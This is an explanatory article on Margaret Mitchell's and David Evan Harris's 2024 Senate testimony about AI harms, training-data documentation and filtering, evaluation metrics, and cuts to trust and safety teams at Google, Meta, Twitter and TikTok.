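# Margaret Mitchell and David Evan Harris at the 2024 US Senate hearing of AI insiders

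## The hearing and the two witnesses from Google and Meta

On September 17, 2024, four former insiders of the artificial intelligence (AI) industry testified before a subcommittee of the United States Senate. Helen Toner had been a board member of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and William Saunders had worked there as a researcher. Margaret Mitchell had co-led a research team on AI ethics at Google. David Evan Harris had managed researchers at Facebook and its parent company, Meta. While Toner and Saunders spoke mostly about systems that did not exist yet, Mitchell and Harris mostly discussed harm from systems already in use and the company staff whose job is to prevent it.

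Large companies tend to divide the work of preventing harm between two teams. A trust and safety team writes and enforces rules against abuse such as fraud, election interference and child exploitation. A responsible AI team studies the company's own AI systems and tries to reduce the harm they cause, for example through bias. Mitchell made her career in responsible AI, while Harris worked in both areas.

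### What a subcommittee hearing can do

The four appeared before the Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired it, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. Senators use such hearings to gather evidence. Witnesses submit written statements, swear an oath and give a shorter version aloud. Senators then take turns questioning them, in this case for five minutes each, and can send more questions afterwards. The official record of an earlier hearing in the series, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2023), includes pages of written answers to such questions.

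A subcommittee cannot make law by itself. Its members can draft a bill and use a hearing to build support for it, but the full committee, both chambers and normally the president must still agree. For example, Senator Amy Klobuchar said at the hearing that two of her bills on AI in election campaigns had cleared the Rules Committee but then stalled because Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader in the Senate, had an issue with them.

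The fullest published text of the questioning is *Transcript*, which Hendrix (2024) edited for the online magazine Tech Policy Press. It has transcription errors, such as "notify" apps for "nudify" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. Where it overlaps with the witnesses' written statements, the statements are the safer guide to wording.

### Why the senators called former insiders

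This was the subcommittee's sixth AI hearing of that Congress, according to an announcement from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, *Blumenthal & Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. Executives had been prominent witnesses at the earlier hearings. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Christina Montgomery of IBM testified in May 2023. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, testified in July, as Hendrix (2023) recorded in *Transcript*. Brad Smith of Microsoft and William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia testified in September 2023.

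Blumenthal recalled that Altman had sat in his office and promised safeguards, red teams (testers who attack a system to find its faults) and "all kinds of guardrails." Hawley said more bluntly that the executives had made rosy predictions and always seemed to have a large financial interest in what they were saying. He said the new witnesses did not have "quite the vested interest," and the subcommittee could start to test the promises with their help.

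Hawley had a point, but he overstated the contrast. The earlier panels had included professors with no product to sell, among them Gary Marcus, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Calling former insiders also did not take the subcommittee far outside the industry, and Mitchell was still working for an AI company when she testified. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, a study of the 2023–2024 hearings, found that participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry."

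Hawley's test did produce something useful. He read Toner a passage from Altman's testimony telling the subcommittee that OpenAI tests extensively and brings in outside experts before it releases a new system, and asked whether it was accurate. Toner answered that one could accurately describe the company's activities that way, but that what mattered was how much testing was enough, who decided, and what incentives drove the decision. Her answer was much less convenient for either side than a plain yes or no, and an outsider would have had trouble giving it.

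### Toner and Saunders

Both OpenAI witnesses concentrated on artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely defined as AI about as capable as people across most tasks. In *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, Toner (2024) wrote that people in Washington often took AGI for science fiction or marketing, while many engineers at the leading companies thought it achievable within 10 or 20 years, and some within one to three. She had learned on OpenAI's board "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line." Under questioning, she gave the example of Microsoft releasing GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without approval from the safety board it had set up with OpenAI to clear such launches.

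In *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, Saunders (2024) thought it plausible that someone would build AGI in as little as three years. He described long periods when he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls and stolen its most advanced models. He added that the team responsible for keeping future systems under control no longer existed, because its leaders and many of its researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed.

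Mitchell and Harris kept some distance from all this. Mitchell told Blumenthal that she did not know what it would mean for an AI system to have human-level intelligence, and that she would rather see developers build models for specific tasks. Harris, a sociologist by training, said he had sat in rooms full of computer scientists who feared that AI would end the human species, and had found it hard to decide where he stood. But he and they wanted nearly the same policies. In *How to Conduct AI Oversight*, an attendee writing for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy also noted the agreement, especially that it was not too late to act.

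Toner has since become interim executive director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the Georgetown University research group she helped found. Saunders joined other former OpenAI employees in an April 2025 court brief that opposed letting OpenAI's nonprofit give up control of the business.

### Margaret Mitchell at Microsoft and Google

Mitchell began in natural language generation, which is getting computers to produce text. As a researcher at Microsoft, she helped connect it with computer vision so that a phone could describe a scene to a blind person. This required neural networks, which needed a lot of data and computing power. In *Written Testimony*, Mitchell (2024) acknowledges that, like many colleagues, she fed her systems blog posts, social media conversations and online photo albums. She also once kept a secret cluster of eight graphics processors in a nearby closet.

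Mitchell's doubts began in 2015, when she gave her system pictures from a Flickr album and it commented on how great they were. The pictures showed a massive explosion at an oil storage terminal, later known as the Buncefield fire, which had wounded dozens of people. Mitchell blames the training data, which leaned toward positive sentiment. She was more troubled that her field was overlooking the link between what it built and the people it might hurt.

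She joined Google in 2016 to work on that link. She studied bias in data and found that collecting more data tended to repeat the same skews. With the support of Google executives, she started a team, named it Ethical AI, and hired the computer scientist Timnit Gebru to lead it with her. The team struggled because Google promoted people for launching things. Mitchell responded in part by turning some ethical practices into things the team could launch. She and her colleagues introduced model cards, documents that state a model's intended uses, its limits and its measured performance for different groups of people.

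The dispute that ended both women's time at Google began over a paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which they wrote with the linguist Emily Bender of the University of Washington, Bender's student Angelina McMillan-Major, and others. It reviewed the risks of ever larger language models. The paper argued that training them takes a lot of energy and money, and that text scraped from the internet overrepresents some people's views in collections too large for anyone to inspect. It also warned that readers find meaning in fluent output when the model has only stitched together likely sequences of words, as a parrot might.

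In late 2020 Google managers asked for the paper to be withdrawn, or at least for the Google employees' names to be removed. Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, said the paper ignored too much relevant work, including research on making models more efficient and less biased. He also said its authors had submitted it for internal review only a day before its deadline. Gebru wanted to know who had objected and why, and she set conditions for staying. Google said it had accepted her resignation, but Gebru said Google had fired her. The paper came out in March 2021, with Mitchell listed as an author under the name "Shmargaret Shmitchell."

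By then Google had dismissed Mitchell too. The company locked her out of her account in January 2021 and fired her on February 19. Google said a review had found several violations of its code of conduct and security policies, including the removal of confidential business documents and other employees' private data. It did not mention her research. According to press reports from the time of the lockout, she had used automated scripts to search her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Mitchell said she had tried to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and to speak up about Gebru's firing, which she had publicly attributed to the same lack of foresight she saw in modern technology.

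Both accounts may be true, because Google described what she did with its files, while she described what she had been trying to do and whom it had annoyed. Google did not publish the evidence from its review, so outsiders cannot judge whether it would have fired an employee who had done the same thing but had not been criticizing the company.

Mitchell leaves all of this out of her written testimony. She thanks Google's executives for their kindness and support, explains model cards, mentions the "Stochastic Parrots" paper as an example of careful research before building, and moves on to her next job. She comes closest in a parenthesis on whistleblowers, where she remarks that a company can easily retaliate against one and legally claim that it has not, but she does not say that she has her own case in mind.

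Mitchell's next job was as chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets for download. But the witness list in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024) describes her as a former Google scientist, and Blumenthal said she was appearing in her personal capacity, not on behalf of her employer. When Harris criticized Hugging Face for hosting copies of an image generator whose training data had included images of child sexual abuse, he added that he did not expect Mitchell to respond for the company. She replied that she had not known about the copies and would like to follow up with him.

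Mitchell continued to publish from Hugging Face after the hearing. In February 2025 she and three colleagues released *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, which argues that the risks to people grow as they hand over more control to a system.

### David Evan Harris at Facebook and Meta

Harris came to the industry from social research. He spent ten years at the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organization, before joining Facebook in 2018. His university profile, CITRIS's *David Evan Harris*, says he managed teams of researchers at Facebook for close to five years, on subjects including election integrity, hate speech, the harassment of journalists and fairness in AI. Harris (2024), in *Written Testimony of David Evan Harris*, says that two of the teams he worked on, Civic Integrity and Responsible AI, "do not exist" today.

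He is right about that, but the teams ended three years apart, and he had left the company before the second one ended. Civic Integrity was a trust and safety team that worked on election interference and related abuse. Facebook dissolved it in December 2020, a month after the US presidential election and a few weeks before the attack on the US Capitol, and moved its staff into a larger integrity group. Executives said the change would bring the team's expertise to the rest of the company. But Frances Haugen, a product manager on the team who later gave internal documents to the press and to Congress, thought Facebook had decided that the danger was over once the vote had passed.

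Meta split up the Responsible AI team in November 2023. Most of its members went to the group building generative AI products and the rest to AI infrastructure, according to Verdict's article *Meta disbands Responsible AI team to focus more on generative AI* (2023), which followed a report in The Information. A Meta spokesperson quoted in the article said that the company still prioritized safe and responsible AI development and that the changes would help it to scale. Harris's sentence is therefore accurate about the teams, but it does not show how many people at Meta were still doing the work, or whether they could still delay a product once they reported to the people building it.

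Harris had left Meta by then. In June 2023, he wrote *What happens when open source AI falls into the wrong hands?* as a former researcher on both teams. So he was still an employee when Civic Integrity ended, but learned about the end of Responsible AI from outside. He told the Senate what year he left but not why.

Since leaving Meta, Harris has taught AI ethics and civic technology at the business school of the University of California, Berkeley. He also advises the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, and the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, for which he helped write two state bills on election deepfakes. He says his priority is now binding regulation of AI, and he has continued to pursue it in California. On the social network Bluesky, he promoted an article he wrote with Drew Liebert, a colleague at the Initiative, about the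 state stepping in while federal inaction left people exposed to deepfakes, data abuse and bias.

### Did all four leave over safety?

Partway through the hearing, Blumenthal told the witnesses that they had all left AI companies "based on concerns about commitment to safety," and none of them corrected him. The description fits Saunders, who resigned in February 2024 and told the Senate he had lost faith that OpenAI would make responsible decisions about AGI by itself.

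It fits Toner only in part. She was a director, not an employee, and she lost her seat in November 2023 after she and other directors removed Altman and he returned within days. The board's public complaint was that Altman had not been consistently candid with it. Safety was part of that complaint. Hawley quoted a later statement by Toner that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes.

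Google fired Mitchell; she did not choose to leave. Her dismissal grew out of a dispute over research into the harms of AI, so Blumenthal had some basis for connecting her departure to safety, but Google gave a different reason for it. Harris may have left Meta over safety, but his testimony does not establish that.

Later in the afternoon Blumenthal spoke more loosely of insiders who had left their companies or distanced themselves "in one way or another," which describes all four witnesses. His earlier description had made it sound as if all four had resigned on principle, though their histories were quite different. It also left out that Google had fired Mitchell. The firing gave her a reason to resent the company, but also direct experience of what can happen when an employee objects from inside.

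## Mitchell's testimony: foresight, training data and documentation

Mitchell says ethics work loses out inside technology companies mainly because of how people are promoted, rather than because of firings. In her words, "you're not promoted for the bad headlines that never exist." An engineer who launches a product can point to it at a performance review, but someone who stops a harmful product cannot prove that the harm would have happened.

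According to Hendrix's transcript, Mitchell said that people who work on safety and ethics consequently advance more slowly than their peers, so fewer of them become leaders and they have little say over how the company behaves. They are usually "left out of the room" when it makes critical decisions about a technology. She said the company still benefits from having their teams because it can tell senators that they exist.

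Harris told a similar story from early in his time at Facebook. When he told a friend of a friend that he had joined the Civic Integrity team, the person said the work sounded interesting but that they never joined teams like that, because the best possible result was that nothing happened, and you could not put that in a performance review. Harris had also heard of people having to show that their work had reduced the number of public relations emergencies, and he asked the senators how anyone could show that.

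These are recollections, and neither witness had promotion figures from Google or Facebook to support them. But the mechanism is easy to believe, partly because it doesn't require anyone at the company to be hostile to ethics. It would also continue under new executives.

Mitchell used model cards to get around this problem because an ethics team could launch them. Writing a card also makes a team do some of the work it might otherwise skip, such as deciding the model's intended uses and testing how it performs for different groups. Model cards spread, and at the hearing Blumenthal described them as common across the industry. But a team can write a card after the model is finished, and much of Mitchell's testimony is about what should happen before then.

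### Training data and what a model can do

Mitchell lists four gaps in how the industry develops AI: research on how training data shapes a model's behavior, measurement of data and models, foresight before development, and transparency that continues after release. She wants the government to pay for research on the first two and to require documentation across all four.

Senator Alex Padilla asked Mitchell to explain the first gap in simple terms, and she compared building a model to baking. A baker knows roughly what another egg will do to a cake. AI developers have ingredients (the data), an oven (the training) and a cake (the model), but no recipes, because they have rarely studied which data produces which behavior. In her written testimony, she said that if the training data contains pictures of children, bomb-making instructions or discriminatory views, people can reasonably predict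 that the model will produce the same. She called for controlled experiments, repeated as models grow, and complained that the field had almost forgotten such methods.

Researchers have since run experiments much like those she described. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on a full dataset and some on versions without biology that might help someone make a weapon. A keyword list flagged any document containing at least two suspect terms. The strictest version removed every flagged document, about 8% of those in the main training phase, while a milder one used a small classifier to restore some harmless documents in the final phase. On the harder of two tests of the removed subject, the filtered models scored no better than chance, and their general abilities did not decline. The researchers then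 tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the missing material. The filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and filtered individual tokens out of the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. They also tested a range of model sizes, as Mitchell had wanted, and found that filtering worked better as models grew. In the largest models, filtering reduced medical ability about as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computing power would have.

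Google had written that its PaLM model could translate between Bengali and English without having seen parallel sentences in the two languages. Mitchell doubted this, since developers seldom know what is in their data. Rathi and Radford also recall an older case that supports her suspicion. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English documents, learned some basic French from scraps quoted in those documents.

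So if something is in the data, a model will probably learn it. It is much less safe to assume that a model can't produce something because it is missing from the data. Mitchell acknowledged that researchers disagree about whether models can produce things with no counterpart in their data. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could still answer questions about the missing biology when given a passage containing the answer, as a search tool might do. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that image generators trained on no unsafe pictures still produced some. In one setup, the unsafe share was 16.6%, and it rose to 25.3% after further training on only safe pictures. These results suggest that a developer cannot certify a model as safe by inspecting the data alone.

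Mitchell also listed bomb instructions and discriminatory views together, but filtering may not work equally well on both. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to trick into misbehaving. They suspect that filtering is good at removing precise knowledge, which comes from a small set of documents, but poor at removing tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) also argues that clean data is not enough, and proposes inserting reflections on safety into the training text.

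Mitchell wondered whether the government could help Common Crawl, whose web collections feed many AI systems, analyze its data before release. This could stop illegal images at the source, but it also raises a political objection. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could use alignment techniques, warns that anyone who filters public data can influence other developers' models without their knowledge. Mitchell's proposal would need a narrow definition of what the government may look for, which she did not offer.

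### Measuring whom a model fails

The second gap Mitchell identifies is in the measurement of both data and models. For models, she recommends disaggregated evaluation, which means reporting results separately for each relevant group of people. She uses cancer detection as an example.

Suppose 100 women and 100 men in a screening program have cancer, and a model finds 80 of the women's cancers and 95 of the men's. Its recall, the share of real cancers it finds, is 80% for women and 95% for men. Its recall for both groups combined is 87.5%, a respectable-sounding figure that doesn't show that the model misses four times as many cancers in women as in men.

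If the model also raises 40 false alarms among the women, its precision, the share of its alarms that are real, is 80 out of 120, or about 67%. Its recall is still 80%, because false alarms do not change how many cancers it misses. If the developer eliminated all 40 false alarms, it could advertise perfect precision for women, even though the model would still miss 20 of every 100 cancers.

Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, can be even more misleading. If the program screened 10,000 women, the model would be right about 9,940, or 99.4%. A useless model that told every woman she was healthy would score 99%. For reasons like this, Mitchell asked the senators not to write "accuracy" into law, and to require whichever measures suit the task.

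### The foresight chart, applied to Gemini

Mitchell uses "foresight" to mean working out who might use a system, whom it might affect and how, before anyone builds or releases it. Due diligence is the research that supports this, which involves reading earlier work, analyzing likely harms, and deciding whether to build the system at all. She thinks some people are better at foresight than others, and that companies overlook this when they say they cannot predict what AI will do and must release it to find out.

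Her chart is meant to make the exercise routine. The columns divide people into users and those affected, and each group into intended and unintended. Unintended users include malicious ones and people the developers forgot about. The rows divide uses into intended, unintended and out of scope, where out-of-scope uses are those for which the system will not work.

Mitchell applied it to Google's Gemini in an article for TIME, three years after Google dismissed her. In February 2024, users found that Gemini's image generator struggled to produce pictures of white people and would draw racially diverse Nazis. The entries below are examples for a system of that kind, not Mitchell's own.

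| | Intended users | Unintended users | Intended people affected | Unintended people affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Intended use** | A teacher wants an accurate picture of German soldiers in 1943 | A child uses a parent's account for homework | Students who see the teacher's picture | Artists whose work is in the training data |
| **Unintended use** | An advertiser passes off a generated crowd as real customers | A bully makes a fake nude of a classmate | Shoppers who believe the advertisement | The classmate |
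| **Out of scope** | A historian asks what a lost building really looked like | Police ask for a suspect's face from a description | Readers of the history | An innocent person who resembles the picture |

Google got the first cell wrong. Mitchell gave the developers credit for foreseeing that an image generator might show mostly white people when a prompt did not specify race. But they seem to have applied the same correction to every request, including historical ones. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, gave a similar explanation in a statement quoted by TRPlane, saying that the company's adjustment to show a variety of people had not accounted for cases that clearly should not show a variety.

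Mitchell offered a guess that Google had not given enough power to the people best at foreseeing uses. This fits her account of promotion, but she no longer worked at the company. She also filled in the chart for Gemini after the failure was public. A fairer test would have developers fill it in before launch and then compare it with what users do. Even a full chart would not settle which of its many possible harms justify delaying a launch.

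### What companies must show

Mitchell's most useful suggestion for lawmakers may be that rules should specify what companies must show and let them decide how to build their systems. As an example of the opposite approach, she told Blumenthal that a seemingly protective law forbidding a system to infer people's gender might prevent a developer from checking whether the system discriminates by gender. Requiring evidence of fair performance would leave the method to the developer. She thought this could even help innovation, since researchers had found ways to guarantee privacy mathematically once privacy became a goal, but she added that this might be naive.

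But someone still has to choose the measure and the passing score. The cancer model could pass a test of precision but fail a test of recall. Companies would lobby hard over that choice, and a regulator without technical staff could easily choose badly.

Mitchell proposes a confidential audit, much like a financial one, to address the usual complaint about trade secrets. Outside experts would sign nondisclosure agreements and then check the training data, the tests and the links between them. This would also address an evasion she describes, in which a company claims to be open about its "training data" but means only the small set used to adapt a finished model to a task, not the far larger collection the model learned from first.

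### What companies now disclose

Disclosure has mostly declined since she testified. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of AI developers, found that the average score had fallen from 58 out of 100 to 40 in a year. The index had added new questions and companies, so not all of the drop reflects a change in behavior. But training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* notes that they had also scored poorly on data in the two earlier editions.

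Some failures were more basic. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, Meta published no technical report for its flagship model, Llama 4. Google, where Mitchell helped invent the model card, released the card for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers asked about the company's public commitments. Among the six companies scored every year, however, Anthropic rose from fifth to second, while OpenAI fell from second to sixth.

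When developers describe their data at all, they tend to do so in general terms. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, says that the model's developers removed duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal information, but its passage on filtering does not say how much they removed or how well the filtering worked. Mitchell had warned about sensitive personal information in particular. Email addresses are easy to find and delete, but software confuses phone and identity numbers with dates, page numbers and mathematics. Timnit Gebru, her former co-lead at Google, told Satyanarayana (2026), in *Timnit Gebru*, that the field still did not follow basic practices such as appropriate documentation.

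Lawmakers have begun to require some of this documentation. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content used to train them. Eleven days after the hearing, California's governor signed AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026 and requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training datasets. A second California law, SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

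These laws enact part of Mitchell's program, but a summary that names broad sources of data would not let an outsider predict what a model will do. Neither California law requires the confidential audit of training data that she proposed. AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque* reported that a White House order of December 2025 proposed a federal framework that could override state AI laws.

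### "General purpose" and AGI

In her testimony, Mitchell calls "general purpose" a myth, "or a way of not being clear." Developers train models on a huge mixture of text and images that happens to contain examples of many tasks. She argues that when they call the result general, they are just declining to say which tasks it can do. Her chart then can't be filled in, because nobody has stated the intended uses. For the same reason, she told the senators that she preferred models built for specific tasks.

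She has since applied the argument to AGI itself. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul et al., 2025), which she co-authored, argues that the term is so contested that it makes it harder for the field to choose good goals. One of the six traps it describes is an "illusion of consensus," in which people seem to agree on a goal but mean different things by it. In a Financial Times interview that June, Mitchell called AGI "just vibes and snake oil," according to Slashdot's *AI Ethics Pioneer Calls Artificial General Intelligence 'Just Vibes and Snake Oil'*.

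At the hearing, Saunders used the definition of artificial general intelligence in OpenAI's charter: highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. People can argue about "most" and "valuable," but the definition is still fairly specific. He also said that OpenAI's newest model had gone from failing to qualify for an international programming contest to winning a gold medal.

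General systems have improved greatly since then. The same model can now write software, translate, and solve research problems in mathematics that specialists could not. This generality is real, whatever one calls it, and developers did not get it by building a separate model for each task. Mitchell's complaint about testing is still valid, because a model that people can use for almost anything is very hard to evaluate for everything. But the filtering experiments suggest that developers could keep a model general and remove only the few subjects that are too dangerous, an option she did not discuss.

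Her critics have concentrated on "stochastic parrots," the phrase from the paper she wrote with Gebru, Bender and others. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, separates seven claims people make with the phrase. It treats some as refuted, including the idea that a language model only tracks which words tend to follow which, because models form internal representations that let them handle problems unlike those they trained on. It is more favorable to the claim that a model cannot take responsibility for what it says, which depends on society as much as on the model. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) argues that the phrase described models trained only to predict text, and that today's products go through much more training than that.

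The critics are right that the parrot metaphor is now a poor guide to what AI can do. Their case weakens Mitchell's testimony much less, because a capable model needs documentation and testing at least as much as a weak one. She has not softened her criticism since. *Generative AI hype distracts us from AI's more important breakthroughs*, which she published in MIT Technology Review in December 2025, presents generative AI as a seductive distraction from the kinds of AI most likely to improve or save people's lives.

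## Harris's testimony: staff cuts, broken promises and binding law

Harris told the senators that trust and safety teams had "shrunk dramatically" in two years. Blumenthal first asked him whether this was true of every company. Harris, whose own two teams at Meta no longer existed, answered that Elon Musk had reportedly let go 81% of Twitter's staff after buying the company in October 2022. He also recommended *Big Tech Backslide*, a report by the advocacy group Free Press, as the most comprehensive study he had seen.

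Neither the figures for Twitter as a whole nor the report's headline number can show how many safety staff left. The 81% covers everyone at Twitter, including people who sold advertisements. Free Press (2023) counted the policies that Meta, Twitter and YouTube had removed in the year to November 1, 2023, and added up the companies' layoffs. It found 17 removed policies and at least 40,750 layoffs, including about 21,000 at Meta, 12,600 at YouTube's parent company Alphabet and 7,000 at Twitter. These layoffs also include all kinds of staff, and most of Alphabet has nothing to do with YouTube. The full report, which Harris attached to his testimony, gives a much smaller and vaguer estimate of "at least several thousand" lost jobs that were critical to moderating content and enforcing policies.

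### Counting safety staff at Twitter

Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, got better figures by using its legal power to demand them. Its *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2024) compares Twitter's worldwide safety staff the day before Musk bought the company with the staff who remained seven months later.

| Twitter staff worldwide | October 27, 2022 | May 31, 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
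| All trust and safety staff, including contractors | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |
| Engineers working on trust and safety | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| Content moderators employed by Twitter | 107 | 51 | −52% |
| Content moderators on contract | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |

Harris was right that Twitter's safety staff had shrunk a lot, but the overall cut was far less than 81%. Free Press was wrong to write that Twitter had removed its entire trust and safety team. Most of the contractors who review posts stayed, while most of the engineers who build the tools left.

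### TikTok, the exception

Harris said that TikTok, whose parent company ByteDance is Chinese, was the one company that had moved the other way, and he warned Blumenthal that he would not like the example. TikTok had been hiring many of the people its competitors let go. Free Press had also left TikTok off its list of backsliders, though it pointed out that TikTok had expanded its policies just before its chief executive testified to Congress.

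The exception did not last. Twenty-four days after the hearing, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism in London (TBIJ, 2024) reported that TikTok planned mass job cuts in its British moderation and safety teams. In July 2025 TikTok announced a plan to cut 150 trust and safety jobs in Berlin, according to Eurofound, an EU agency that tracks large layoffs. A month later the company put several hundred more British jobs at risk, according to AFP's *TikTok's UK content moderation jobs at risk in AI shift* (2025).

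The cuts continued in 2026. *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (The Straits Times, 2026) covered layoffs in Asia and Europe. In August, *TikTok shutters Nashville office, lays off 250 employees* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that the layoffs included moderation staff. By November, fired moderators were fighting TikTok's move to "AI-first" moderation, according to *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026).

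TikTok disputes that these changes reduce safety. It told TBIJ that it expected to spend $2 billion on trust and safety in 2024 and that automated systems already made 80% of its removals. It told AFP that it was concentrating its operations in fewer places. The Communication Workers Union, which represents some of the British staff, replied that AI moderation still depends on exploited human moderators in poorer countries, which would mean that some of the work has moved there.

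### What the companies said, and what headcount shows

The day after Harris testified, his former employer, Meta, gave the Senate Intelligence Committee a very different account. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said in *Testimony of Nick Clegg* (Clegg, 2024) that the company had around 40,000 people working on safety and security and had invested more than $20 billion in the area since 2016. Under questioning, he added that the number of people was slightly up. Senator Michael Bennet replied that he was "deeply, deeply skeptical" of such numbers because they do not show what the investment really is.

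Clegg and Harris could both have been right, because Meta could close two specialist teams and still employ as many people overall, especially in a total that mixes safety with security. Clegg had also praised Meta's fact-checking network, which had nearly 100 partners working in more than 60 languages. In January 2025, less than four months later, Meta announced that it would end the program in the United States and rely on notes written by users. This was one of the biggest changes that followed, but it would not have affected Clegg's total because the fact-checkers worked for outside organizations. One critic quoted in Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* said that much of what the fact-checkers flagged was probably spam and clickbait rather than politics.

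Free Press's count of removed policies assumes that the policies made platforms better, and not everyone agrees. Free Press counted it as backsliding when platforms stopped removing false claims about Covid-19. But Senator Marco Rubio reminded Clegg that platforms had once dismissed as false the theory that the virus escaped from a laboratory, and that US intelligence agencies had since come to take it seriously.

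Headcount has a similar weakness. A safety team may shrink because the company cares less, because software now does the work, or because a contractor does it somewhere cheaper. According to Hendrix, Kent Walker of Alphabet told the same committee that the share of YouTube views going to videos that break the site's rules had fallen from one in 100 to one in 1,000, largely because of AI. The company measured this itself, and the figure depends on what the rules forbid, but it is closer to what users experience than a staff total.

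The Australian figures for Twitter cover how it handled reports as well as its staff numbers. After the cuts, the median time to respond to a report of hate rose from 10 hours to 12 for tweets and from 16 hours to 28 for direct messages. The direct messages matter more, because Twitter had no automated detection of hate there and relied entirely on reports. The share of reports that Twitter upheld hardly changed, falling from 0.86% to 0.75%. eSafety also cites research that found the weekly number of antisemitic tweets doubled after Musk bought the company. The staff cuts should not be blamed for all of that increase, because Musk was letting banned users return at the same time.

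A low headcount is therefore a reason to ask questions, and a sudden fall is a stronger reason, but neither is enough to rank companies by safety. In May 2025, after TikTok had begun its cuts, the advocacy group GLAAD still gave it the highest score of any major platform for the safety, privacy and expression of LGBTQ users, according to Newsday.

Even so, the trend Harris described has continued. Free Press (2024) found that none of the companies it contacted agreed to add trust and safety or moderation staff before the US election. In 2025, Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* described rolling layoffs at Meta, Google and Microsoft that made careers in the field less secure.

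### Safety teams at AI developers

AI developers have much smaller safety teams, and what is publicly known about them is mostly that they have opened and closed. OpenAI's team for controlling future systems no longer existed when Saunders testified. Toner told the senators that OpenAI had also reassigned the respected expert it hired to run its preparedness work, which tests models for dangerous abilities. A month after the hearing, OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI. In February 2026 it also disbanded a small team called Mission Alignment.

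These closures are a poor measure of total effort, because OpenAI moved many of the people to other teams. Some left for competitors, including Jan Leike, who had co-led the team Saunders worked on and went to Anthropic to do similar research. Mitchell's complaint that ethics staff are absent when companies make critical decisions may matter more than the number of teams, but it is much harder for an outsider to check.

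### Why Harris thinks voluntary promises fail

Harris explained the cuts with a story that he said circulated in at least two of the biggest technology companies. A group of people are running from a bear that will eat the slowest, so each person only has to outrun one other. In this story, the runners are technology companies and the bear is a regulator such as the Senate, so any further spending on trust and safety is a waste as long as a company can point to a competitor doing worse.

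If companies think this way, Twitter's cuts made it less risky for the others to cut, since Twitter was now sure to lag behind them. The dates fit fairly well, as Musk dismissed half of Twitter's staff in early November 2022, and Alphabet and Meta cut safety staff the following year. But Meta announced its first mass layoffs only five days after Musk's, and much of the industry was then shedding people it had hired during the pandemic. The story may describe an attitude better than it explains the layoffs.

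Harris's main example of failed self-regulation was Facebook. In 2018 the company tried to make time on its platforms "time well spent" by showing fewer viral videos and more posts from friends and family. He said this left a gap for TikTok, and that Facebook and Instagram were now trying to win users back with Reels, which are essentially the same kind of video.

Mark Zuckerberg told investors in early 2018 that showing fewer viral videos had reduced time on Facebook by about 50 million hours a day. But TikTok would probably have grown anyway, because it had an unusually good recommendation system and a huge advertising budget. It is also unclear whether Facebook's change was socially responsible. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported, from documents Frances Haugen had taken, that Facebook's own researchers thought the new ranking rewarded outrage. The example is better evidence that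 a company can lose business by acting alone than that acting alone will do good.

Harris wanted laws that bind every company at once, and he warned that lobbyists would try to weaken them. In California he had seen lobbyists ask legislators at the last minute to replace "shall" with "may." In a bill requiring companies to label AI-generated video, for example, that change would replace a duty with permission to do something companies can already do. He did not name the bills or the lobbyists, so his account is hard to check.

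Harris contrasted this lobbying with quotations from ten chief executives, which he presented as calls for regulation. Some were weaker than that. Arvind Krishna of IBM favored regulation as long as it was "light touch," and Jensen Huang of Nvidia mostly observed that other industries have a lot of regulation. Dario Amodei of Anthropic went much further, writing that rigorous standards might substantially slow AI development and that this might be necessary.

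### The record of the White House commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing models before release, protecting them from theft and marking AI-generated content. Nine more companies joined later. Harris told the senators there had been "very little clear progress."

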